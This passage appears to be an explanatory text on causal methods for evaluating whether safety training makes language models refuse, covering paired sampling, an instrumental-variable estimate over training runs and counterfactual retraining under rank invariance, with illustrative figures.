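For the share of answers that begin with "Sorry", the variance per pair of answers falls from 0.45 to 0.21, so the developer needs less than half as many answers for the same precision. The average difference is still 30 points. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer answers on standard tests, and they expect to need fewer when the models are fine-tuned versions of the same base. The models must share a vocabulary.

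The difference between the checkpoints does not establish that the safety data caused it. The second checkpoint may be a base model that also lacks all the other post-training, or it may come from a run that engineers left without safety training because the base model's outputs looked calm.

An instrument can help with this second question. An analyst with the company's 1,000 runs could record the probability, which has no sampling noise, that each finished model gives to "Sorry" on a certain prompt, and use it as the outcome. If that probability were 10.5 points higher on average in flagged runs, the Wald ratio would be 10.5/0.35, or 30 points among compliers. But this average over runs does not supply the weights of the model that would have existed without the safety set, so the analyst cannot swap in that model and generate its answer.

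The developer could create such weights by retraining from the same base without the safety set, but then training noise matters. Suppose five such reruns give "Sorry" probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and that in each rerun "Sorry" is less likely relative to both other tokens than it was in the original run. Under stability, the chance that the answer would still have begun with "Sorry" is 17%, 33%, 50%, 67% or 83%, depending on the rerun. Neither reusing the sampler's noise nor generating more answers from any one rerun reduces this spread. To choose among the reruns, the developer would need an assumption about training noise, such as rank invariance. If the original run was the most likely to refuse of several trained with the safety set, rank invariance would pair it with the rerun at 50%, and the chance would be 83%.
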